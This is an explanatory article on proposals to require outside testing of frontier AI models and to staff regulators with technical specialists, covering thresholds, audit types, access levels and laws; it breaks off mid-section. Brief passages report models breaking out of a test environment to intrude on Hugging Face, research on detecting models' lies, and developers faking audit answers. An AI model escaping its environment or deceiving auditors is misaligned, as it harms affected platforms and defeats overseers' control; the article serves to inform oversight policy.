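# Mandatory External Testing and Specialist Regulatory Staff for Frontier AI

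## Frontier models, their developers and the bodies that oversee them

Mandatory external testing is a proposed rule that would require the companies building the most capable AI models to let outsiders examine those models and the precautions around them. A companion proposal would give the public bodies that oversee these companies their own technical specialists. Both concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. A single frontier model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas an older AI program such as a spam filter does only one job. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls all general-purpose models "foundation models" and reserves "frontier" for the most capable of them.

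The developer (EU law says "provider") is the company that trains a model and decides on its release. Few companies can do this at the frontier, mainly because training takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute". *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much compute five of the leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which older sources call xAI) 0.6 million. These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

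Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish "open-weight" models that anybody can download and run. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. A rule that applies to a handful of firms can therefore cover today's frontier, but if that lag holds, models with much the same hacking ability will be free to download within a year.

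### Compute and revenue as legal thresholds

A law that puts duties on frontier developers has to define which models it covers, and "most capable" is too vague for a court to apply. Legislators have mostly chosen to define them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's frontier AI law, gives the usual American threshold of more than 10^26 operations, including any training the developer adds after the original run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

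An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at peak speed, so a single chip would need about three thousand years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 would need around sixteen hours at full speed. Real training runs are less efficient and use only part of the fleet, but the largest developers can easily reach the threshold.

The number of operations used to train a model, known as training compute, is a rough guide to what the model can do, since models trained with more compute tend to do better on tests of ability. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, that fairly settled methods exist for counting it, and that the data centre's operator may be able to check the count. Test results and user numbers come too late to trigger duties about how to train the model safely, because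 the first require a trained model and the second a released one.

The same paper acknowledges that compute thresholds have weaknesses. Training compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, and developers increasingly use compute while the model is answering a question, which the training figure leaves out. The paper concludes that a compute threshold works best as an easily applied first filter to identify developers who may deserve a closer look.

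A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dated the first model above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Yet CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, reports that Epoch's list had only three in May 2026. The projection may have been too high, but the list is more likely an undercount, because it can include only models whose compute outsiders can estimate. All three models came from xAI and OpenAI, and it would be very odd if Google and Anthropic, which have more computing power than xAI, had built none that large. A regulator who relied on public figures would also miss models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate.

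The EU's threshold, by contrast, is so low that it may soon cover too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. California's law does require a state department to review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

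Revenue is the second common threshold, and it measures which developers can bear the cost of compliance. California reserves its heavier duties for developers whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The stated aim is to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but legislators also raised the figure from $100 million in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Bommasani and colleagues caution against setting thresholds by company size, because a small firm can build an influential and possibly risky model, as DeepSeek did in China. The California legislature partly accepts this point, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it leaves that risk for a later law.

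### The harms testers look for

American state laws concentrate on "catastrophic risk". California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

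The fear about weapons is that a model could help someone with bad intentions do what their lack of expertise would otherwise have prevented. California's definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, so a tester has to work out how much the model adds to what a determined person could find without it, which is harder than checking whether the model will discuss pathogens.

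AI-enabled cyberattacks, previously a hypothetical risk, have become a policy problem during 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, the episode markedly increased the Trump administration's concern about frontier AI. The ability to find vulnerabilities is difficult for testers to judge because defenders can use it to fix systems and attackers can use it to break into them.

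A model can also act against the wishes of the people running it, even without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) recounts the incident for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Testers look for such behaviour by giving a model a task and an opportunity to break the rules, and watching what it does.

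A model can also be stolen. It consists largely of its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall it. To assess this risk, an outsider would have to examine the company's computer security, because tests of the model's behaviour don't show how well the weights are protected.

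European rules cover a wider range of risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

### Where in a model's life an outsider could test

Training a frontier model can take months, and the developer saves copies along the way. An outsider could test those copies for early signs of dangerous abilities, or check the data centre's security before there is much to steal, but only if they know that training is under way. The European Commission requires providers to notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This gives the EU earlier warning than a rule that applies only at release.

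After a model is trained, the developer's staff usually use it to write code or run experiments before the public sees it. At this stage the model may have access to the company's internal systems and fewer safeguards than the public version will have. Some models may never go beyond internal use. California's law covers this period lightly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. An outside tester could do more, for instance by checking what the model can reach inside the company and whether the monitoring would catch it misbehaving.

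Release gets more attention than any other stage. Under the California law, a developer deploys a model when it lets somebody outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Providing a model mainly for evaluation does not count, so a developer can bring in testers early without triggering the duties that come with release. Some proposals go further and include a release gate, which bars release until outsiders have tested the model or until it has passed. For open-weight models, the last useful time to intervene is before release, because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

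Developers keep changing closed models after release by training them further, connecting them to new tools and adjusting their safeguards. After enough changes, earlier test results no longer describe the current model. California asks for a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, but leaves the developer to explain how it decides what is substantial. An alternative is to examine the company on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, regardless of what it releases.

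### Three kinds of public body

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models but cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Both used to have "AI Safety Institute" in their names, and CSIS interprets the renaming as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, works through voluntary agreements and cannot stop a company from withdrawing. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess models before public release.

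The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is an enforcer. It can demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It has held these powers only since 2 August 2026 and describes technical talks with providers as its first tool. But *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August. In September, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman who publicly raised the possibility of a recall after incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

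In the American states, the enforcer is typically the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, only the attorney general can enforce the new Illinois act. Staff in an attorney general's office know how to investigate a company and take it to court, but judging whether a test for bioweapons knowledge was any good takes different expertise.

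Standards bodies define good practice so that testers have something to measure against. They do not police companies, and they generally do not test products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, develops standards in the United States, and the International Organization for Standardization develops them internationally. These standards are usually voluntary until a law refers to them. California's law takes a light approach, requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards.

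### From pledges to the first audit law

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, that outsiders would test their systems before release. That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the source of the 10^26 figure that most state bills still use, and governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI safety summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories and ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares. The companies' commitments were all voluntary, and a new president could rescind the executive order, as Donald Trump did.

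The EU was the first to pass binding law, adopting its AI Act in 2024, but the Act sets out frontier developers' duties only in broad terms. Independent experts detailed these duties in a voluntary Code of Practice, which they submitted to the Commission on 10 July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

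California and New York enacted frontier laws later in 2025. New York's bill required outside examination from the start, and California's legislators added a similar requirement to theirs in July 2025, but both requirements were removed before the governors signed the bills. After Mythos, the federal government briefly came close to something stronger. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible executive order requiring future models to be "proven safe" before release, but the order issued in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme.

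*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 as the first in any state to make large developers hire an independent third party for a yearly audit. The audits start in January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, so press reports of safety audits of AI models overstate the requirement. Lawmakers cited by Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so a duty in one of them is hard for a large developer to avoid.

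### The two proposals

The first proposal would legally require frontier developers to let independent outsiders test their models and safety practices. The second would staff the public bodies that oversee developers with technical specialists who could run such tests themselves or find flaws in tests run by others.

Mandatory external testing and specialist regulatory staff each achieve little without the other. Whoever receives a test report must be able to judge whether the tester tried hard enough and whether a bad result warrants a recall or something milder. An official without that knowledge must take the tester's or the developer's word for it. Specialists with no right of access can study only what a company chooses to show them. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a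 company blog post.

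## What counts as external testing

Giving outsiders a right of access settles little until someone decides what they should find out. The field's vocabulary isn't much help. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to expose its flaws) interchangeably, and then expect different things from the same exercise.

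Recent papers define "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks on what a system produces, and "assurance" for checks that also cover how the organisation works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside scrutiny of frontier developers, uses "audit" for checks on the whole organisation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), which reviews the literature on one type of AI audit, found that over half of the documents never specified the auditor's role, and concluded that most of these "audits" looked more like evaluations. A bill that requires an "independent audit" without defining it could therefore mean anything from a week of adversarial testing on a chatbot to a multi-year inspection of a company.

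### Evaluation, compliance and adequacy

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law or its own safety framework requires. A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it will identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risk. An adequacy assessment judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough, regardless of what it promised. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between compliance and adequacy in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, though they prefer "review" where a company sets its own rules and keep "audit" for legal duties.

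Suppose a developer called Halden has a very thin safety framework, which promises only to give every new model a multiple-choice quiz on microbiology and to hold back any model that scores above 90%. The latest model scores 84%, a manager signs the form, and Halden releases it. A compliance auditor would check the records and pass Halden, because it followed its framework exactly. An adequacy assessor would fail the framework, because a quiz on textbook microbiology can't show whether the model could talk a beginner through laboratory work, and because the framework doesn't cover cyberattacks or stolen weights. A team of biologists evaluating the model itself might spend three weeks trying to get dangerous help from it and get nothing useful, so the model would pass. Halden would have released a harmless model only by luck, because its framework would probably have let a dangerous one through.

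A developer can also take adequate precautions and still breach its own framework. Suppose Halden rewrites its framework to include realistic laboratory tests, outside biologists and strict security around the weights. Staff run every test but forget to get the board's sign-off, which the framework requires before release. An adequacy assessor could reasonably be satisfied with the precautions, but a compliance auditor would have to record a breach. And if testers find that the next model can plan an attack on a power grid, the model has failed its evaluation, but Halden may have done nothing wrong. A good framework is meant to catch such models, and the developer deserves blame only if it releases the model anyway.

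A compliance audit is therefore only as demanding as the text the auditor works from. A developer can hardly break a promise to "test appropriately". Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers could translate a framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. This makes a breach easier to spot but doesn't make the promises stronger. Brundage and colleagues note that if a company claims only that it thought about safety before a release, checking the claim achieves little. They want auditors to measure developers against outside standards and good practice too, so an audit in their sense includes a good deal of adequacy assessment. The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 is a compliance audit, and Halden's first framework would fail it only if the act itself demands something better.

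### What testers see, when, and who hears about it

External tests also vary in scope, from the model alone, to the model with its filters and monitoring, to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole company, because an auditor who correctly assesses one part can still misjudge the overall risk. A test of the public model alone can miss riskier internal versions, later changes and weak security around the weights. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out when a program breaks the job into small steps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody had proposed auditing whether a developer's staff understand the systems they are building, so even proposals for whole-company audits left this out.

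Testers' access to the model can be shallow or deep. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) starts with testers who get no access before release and have to use the same product as customers. The product's safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

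With "black-box" access, the tester can question the model before release but can't look inside it. The developer can still switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Without these changes, a tester can't tell whether a model that refuses a request is able to fulfil it. With "grey-box" access, the tester can also see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and can train the model further on data they choose. Further training can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. With "white-box" access, the tester can observe and alter all of the model's internal activity.

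Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model separately from access to it. A developer might give a tester only a list of its safeguards, or also the thresholds at which its filters act, full transcripts of its internal tests and a detailed breakdown of the training data. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the word vague, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a significant jump in capability. They would reserve white-box access and comprehensive information for the largest advances, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result, or for when better privacy technology makes such access safer to give.

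Time also matters. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues expect testers who have one to three weeks to find mostly obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tests and can seldom build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the outsiders didn't test.

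Someone must also decide what to tell the public about a review. Homewood and colleagues list options ranging from saying nothing, to acknowledging only that a review took place, to publishing a detailed report with follow-up actions. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published reports on new models sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods.

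The terms of an outside investigation can be very narrow, even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

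### Why access limits the conclusion

If a tester gets a model to write working attack code, that shows the model can do it, however limited the tester's access was. Finding nothing is evidence of safety only to the extent that the tester would have found a danger had there been one, which depends on what they could see and try. Developers mostly want outsiders to confirm that a model is safe, and that conclusion requires deeper access.

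Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much an auditor's access to a model affects the audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. In one task, the simulated auditor had to detect cheating: the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as its response to the auditor's query. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and neither more queries nor a larger network helped. The average score rose to roughly 0.7 when auditors could see every layer of the model.

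Access mattered far less for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. The model's outputs already contain that information, so the auditor mainly needed more queries and enough computing power to learn from them.

The third task, detecting lies told by four large language models, is the closest of the three to frontier testing. On average, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internals scored 0.90. An auditor with only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and a view of that layer scored 0.98. Seeing more layers added almost nothing. But the best-equipped auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on.

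The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, so the numbers won't apply to a frontier model. The general finding about cheating probably will, because a developer can fake a plausible answer much more easily than all the internal activity that would have produced it. The lie-detection result suggests that deep access doesn't guarantee a good test. A law requiring white-box access for every test would demand more than some questions need, but auditors with only black-box access would struggle to catch a dishonest developer.

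### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues turn this link between access and confidence into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
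|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Most of what the company tells them | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
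| AAL-3, high | Years, with continuous monitoring | Full internals of all models, records of computing use, any document or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | That the hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

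After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding is useful, but it goes out of date quickly and doesn't cover abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between the company's paperwork and its practice, or models the auditor wasn't told about.

At AAL-2 the auditor relies more on direct evidence than on what the company says. They repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get, and review how staff decided to release it. This should expose sloppy work and selective reporting. An AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of noticing that Halden's board never signed off, whereas an AAL-1 auditor could easily accept an assurance that it had. But a company determined to hide a model could still do so at AAL-2.

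AAL-3 is meant to close most of that gap. The auditor tracks what the company's chips are doing and can therefore state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and assumes that the company, or the state behind it, will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

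The dates for the top two levels are optimistic. They depend on significant investment starting soon, and elsewhere the paper calls AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 apparently infeasible for now. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the paper counts that review among the first AAL-1 audits. A law requiring AAL-1 today would mostly make existing good practice compulsory.

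### The industry's own classification

Developers classify external testing by what it does for them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, lists three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, examine whether those tests measure what they are supposed to, or review all the reasoning from the results to the claim that the model is safe. In one of the Forum's examples, a reviewer of a test of knowledge about pathogens should ask whether it measures the ability to make a weapon or just a general grasp of microbiology, a question that would reveal the flaw in Halden's quiz.

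For robustness, assessors use their own methods, including trying to break through the safeguards as a malicious user would. Supplementation means giving the developer expertise or extra staff, for instance to design a test in a field its own staff don't know well. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation is less about judging safety claims. The work is useful, but it shouldn't satisfy a testing requirement.

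The Forum's account excludes regulatory compliance and wider auditing, and it leaves the timing and depth of outside assessment largely to the developer. Methodology reviewers work within the developer's framework, so they are better placed to object to a poor test of biological risk than to a danger threshold set far too high. Of the three questions outsiders could answer about Halden, the Forum's account covers the one on model evaluation well and the other two only in part.

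In a 2026 post, Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws a different distinction, between generating facts and analysing existing evidence. METR and the UK AI Security Institute do the first when they test models for dangerous abilities, and METR did the second when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. Buck suspects that the two jobs need quite different skills and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* group them together. If that's right, a single licence for "AI auditors" would be a mistake, because a team that is excellent at breaking into systems may be bad at judging a company's overall argument for safety.

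### Hard cases

External testing, in the broadest sense, is any examination of a model or its developer by people who don't work for the developer. That definition is hard to apply to a contractor whom the developer picks and pays. Asking who pays is less useful than Bogen's test of independence, which is whether the developer controls which systems the outsider examines, what questions they ask and what they disclose. A biologist who writes test questions to the developer's specifications is in effect temporary staff. A firm that chooses its own methods and can publish an unwelcome finding is doing external testing even if the developer pays its fee, although the hope of repeat business may still influence it. Brundage and colleagues accept paid auditors on conditions, one being that payment doesn't depend on the result, but they don't regard a company's internal audit department as independent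 enough.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues they have found problems that developers then fixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by companies themselves or by vendors they select. The government testing is clearly external, and because the testers are public bodies, they don't depend on the developer for income. But it isn't mandatory, and it consists mainly of evaluating models, which is not the same as auditing the company. The developer also decides how much the testers see and for how long. The UK institute was one of the evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

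Assessors who work inside a company, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic and several organisations do at OpenAI, are harder to classify. They probably come closer to AAL-2 than anybody else so far, since they can see internal systems and talk to staff. But they depend on the company for that access, and *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. These assessors still count as external if another organisation employs them and they can publish conclusions that the company dislikes. Readers may have to accept those conclusions without seeing the private facts behind them, which means relying heavily on the assessor's reputation. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult.

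A researcher with only public access, by contrast, is as independent as a tester can be, because nobody at the company can narrow their questions or edit their findings. But they start after release and see only what customers see. When a company discloses little, they also have to decide how to interpret the missing information. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers on safety, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had revealed so little, and Buck recalls that some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. Access is less limited for open-weight models, which a researcher with enough computing power can look inside and retrain without the developer's permission. They still won't learn how the company makes decisions or what it has chosen not to release.

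## What laws and bills require

Illinois law requires only a little more than Halden's first safety framework contained. From January 2028, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, protection of the model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Halden could keep its microbiology quiz, add a paragraph on each missing subject and pass the audit, as long as its staff followed the framework.

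California and New York also require developers to publish their precautions and follow them, but do not require an auditor to check that they do. None of the three states requires outside testing of models. EU law requires testing but lets the provider do it. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute still tests models by agreement. Stronger requirements appear mainly in bills.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | What outsiders examine | Who examines, and how often | After a bad result | Must anyone test the model? |
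|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The model, if the AI Office chooses | The AI Office or experts it appoints; no schedule | Orders, restriction or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the provider |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories with such models | The model | Qualified independent evaluators, before release | The provider must decide whether the risk is acceptable; the AI Office can step in | Yes, outsiders too, with two exceptions |
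| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (enacted) | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Nothing | Nobody | No outside result to act on | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted; audits from 2028) | As in California | Compliance with the act's rules on frameworks | An auditor the developer hires, yearly | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No |
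| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Above 10^26 operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework | An auditor the developer hires, yearly | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Depends on later regulations |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Adequacy of precautions, as well as the yearly audit | A federally licensed assessor, at least every six months | The same fines; possible emergency order | Not expressly |
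| New York S10373 (bill) | Large developers under New York law | Compliance with the developer's own framework | A verifier the developer hires, yearly | Fines for breaking the framework, as in Illinois | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers above 10^26 operations | The model | The Department of Energy, before deployment | A report to the developer; no pass mark | Yes, the government |

### The European Union

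Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. These must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Halden's multiple-choice microbiology quiz would fall short because it is well behind the state of the art, but Halden could comply by having its own staff run better tests.

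Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents don't show whether the provider is complying with the act. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the panel of independent scientists that advises it. The office can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can demand access through an API (the interface that other programs use to query a model) or by other technical means, and can ask for the source code.

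No American frontier law in force gives a public body comparable access. However, the AI Office has no duty to use its power to test. The article would allow a provider to release one model after another without the Office evaluating any of them.

If such an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the AI Office can order safeguards or a recall. A poor result doesn't lead directly to a fine, but Article 101 allows one if the provider ignores such an order or refuses access to the model for evaluation.

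The provider's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Code of Practice goes further than the act on external testing. Its appendix on independent external evaluators commits signatories to have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate a model. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. No American state requires such testing, but the Code's commitment has two exceptions.

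Signatories don't need outside evaluators if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks than the older one, and the provider must know of no difference that would make it riskier. The weak point is that the provider makes this comparison itself. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The exemption is a sensible way to avoid retesting every small or cheap model. It shouldn't exempt many flagship models, which developers release because they are more capable than earlier ones.

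The other exception applies when a provider can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, it can go ahead without outside evaluators, but it must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A provider that wanted to avoid outsiders could set its standards for evaluators very high and then report that nobody met them. The AI Office could challenge that, but it would have to know the field well enough to name a qualified evaluator.

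A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did. It must then show the Commission that it meets Article 55 in some other adequate way. That could include outside testing, but the article doesn't require it.

### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, and its audit requirement applies only to developers above both.

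Lawyers disagree about when the act takes effect. Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both give 1 January 2027, whereas another law firm, Cooley, gives 1 January 2028. The act has no effective-date clause. Under Illinois's general rule, a bill that lawmakers pass by the end of May without one takes effect on the following 1 January, which points to 2027. The act's ban on large developers operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement also starts on 1 January 2027, which would make no sense if the act took effect a year later.

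The final text postpones only the framework and the audit. It sets no later date for transparency reports on new models or reports of serious incidents, so these should start in 2027. The confusion over dates probably comes from a late amendment. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks. That section requires a large developer to publish a framework on the ten subjects, follow it, explain any important changes, publish a report with each new model, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses internal controls, such as whether a senior person has the authority to enforce the framework. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection because they are in other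 sections of the act.

None of this requires the auditor to run the model. The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but an auditor can usually tell from records and interviews whether a company kept its promises. One of the ten subjects is how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. The developer only has to describe its approach and does not have to bring in outside testers. A sentence promising to consult outside experts where appropriate would probably satisfy this requirement.

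The Illinois act doesn't require auditors to verify "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures," which Cooley lists as part of AI audits. A conscientious auditor might well want to do so anyway. But if Halden promised to run a filter and ran it, the auditor could report compliance without finding out whether the filter stopped anything.

The Illinois act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, but it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The first audits may therefore come some time after that date. Developers must also have a framework under the act from that day, so an auditor who started promptly would have almost no period of compliance to examine. Large developers already publish frameworks under California law, and auditors could use those to prepare.

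The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A finding that the developer broke its framework can lead to a penalty, because breaking the framework violates the act. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act does not give any official the power to stop a release.

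### The FRONTIER Act

Unlike the Illinois audit, a federal bill would add a judgement of whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The bill had five original cosponsors, including the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

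Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Two tiers of bigger companies would face outside examination. A "large" developer took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" developer took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

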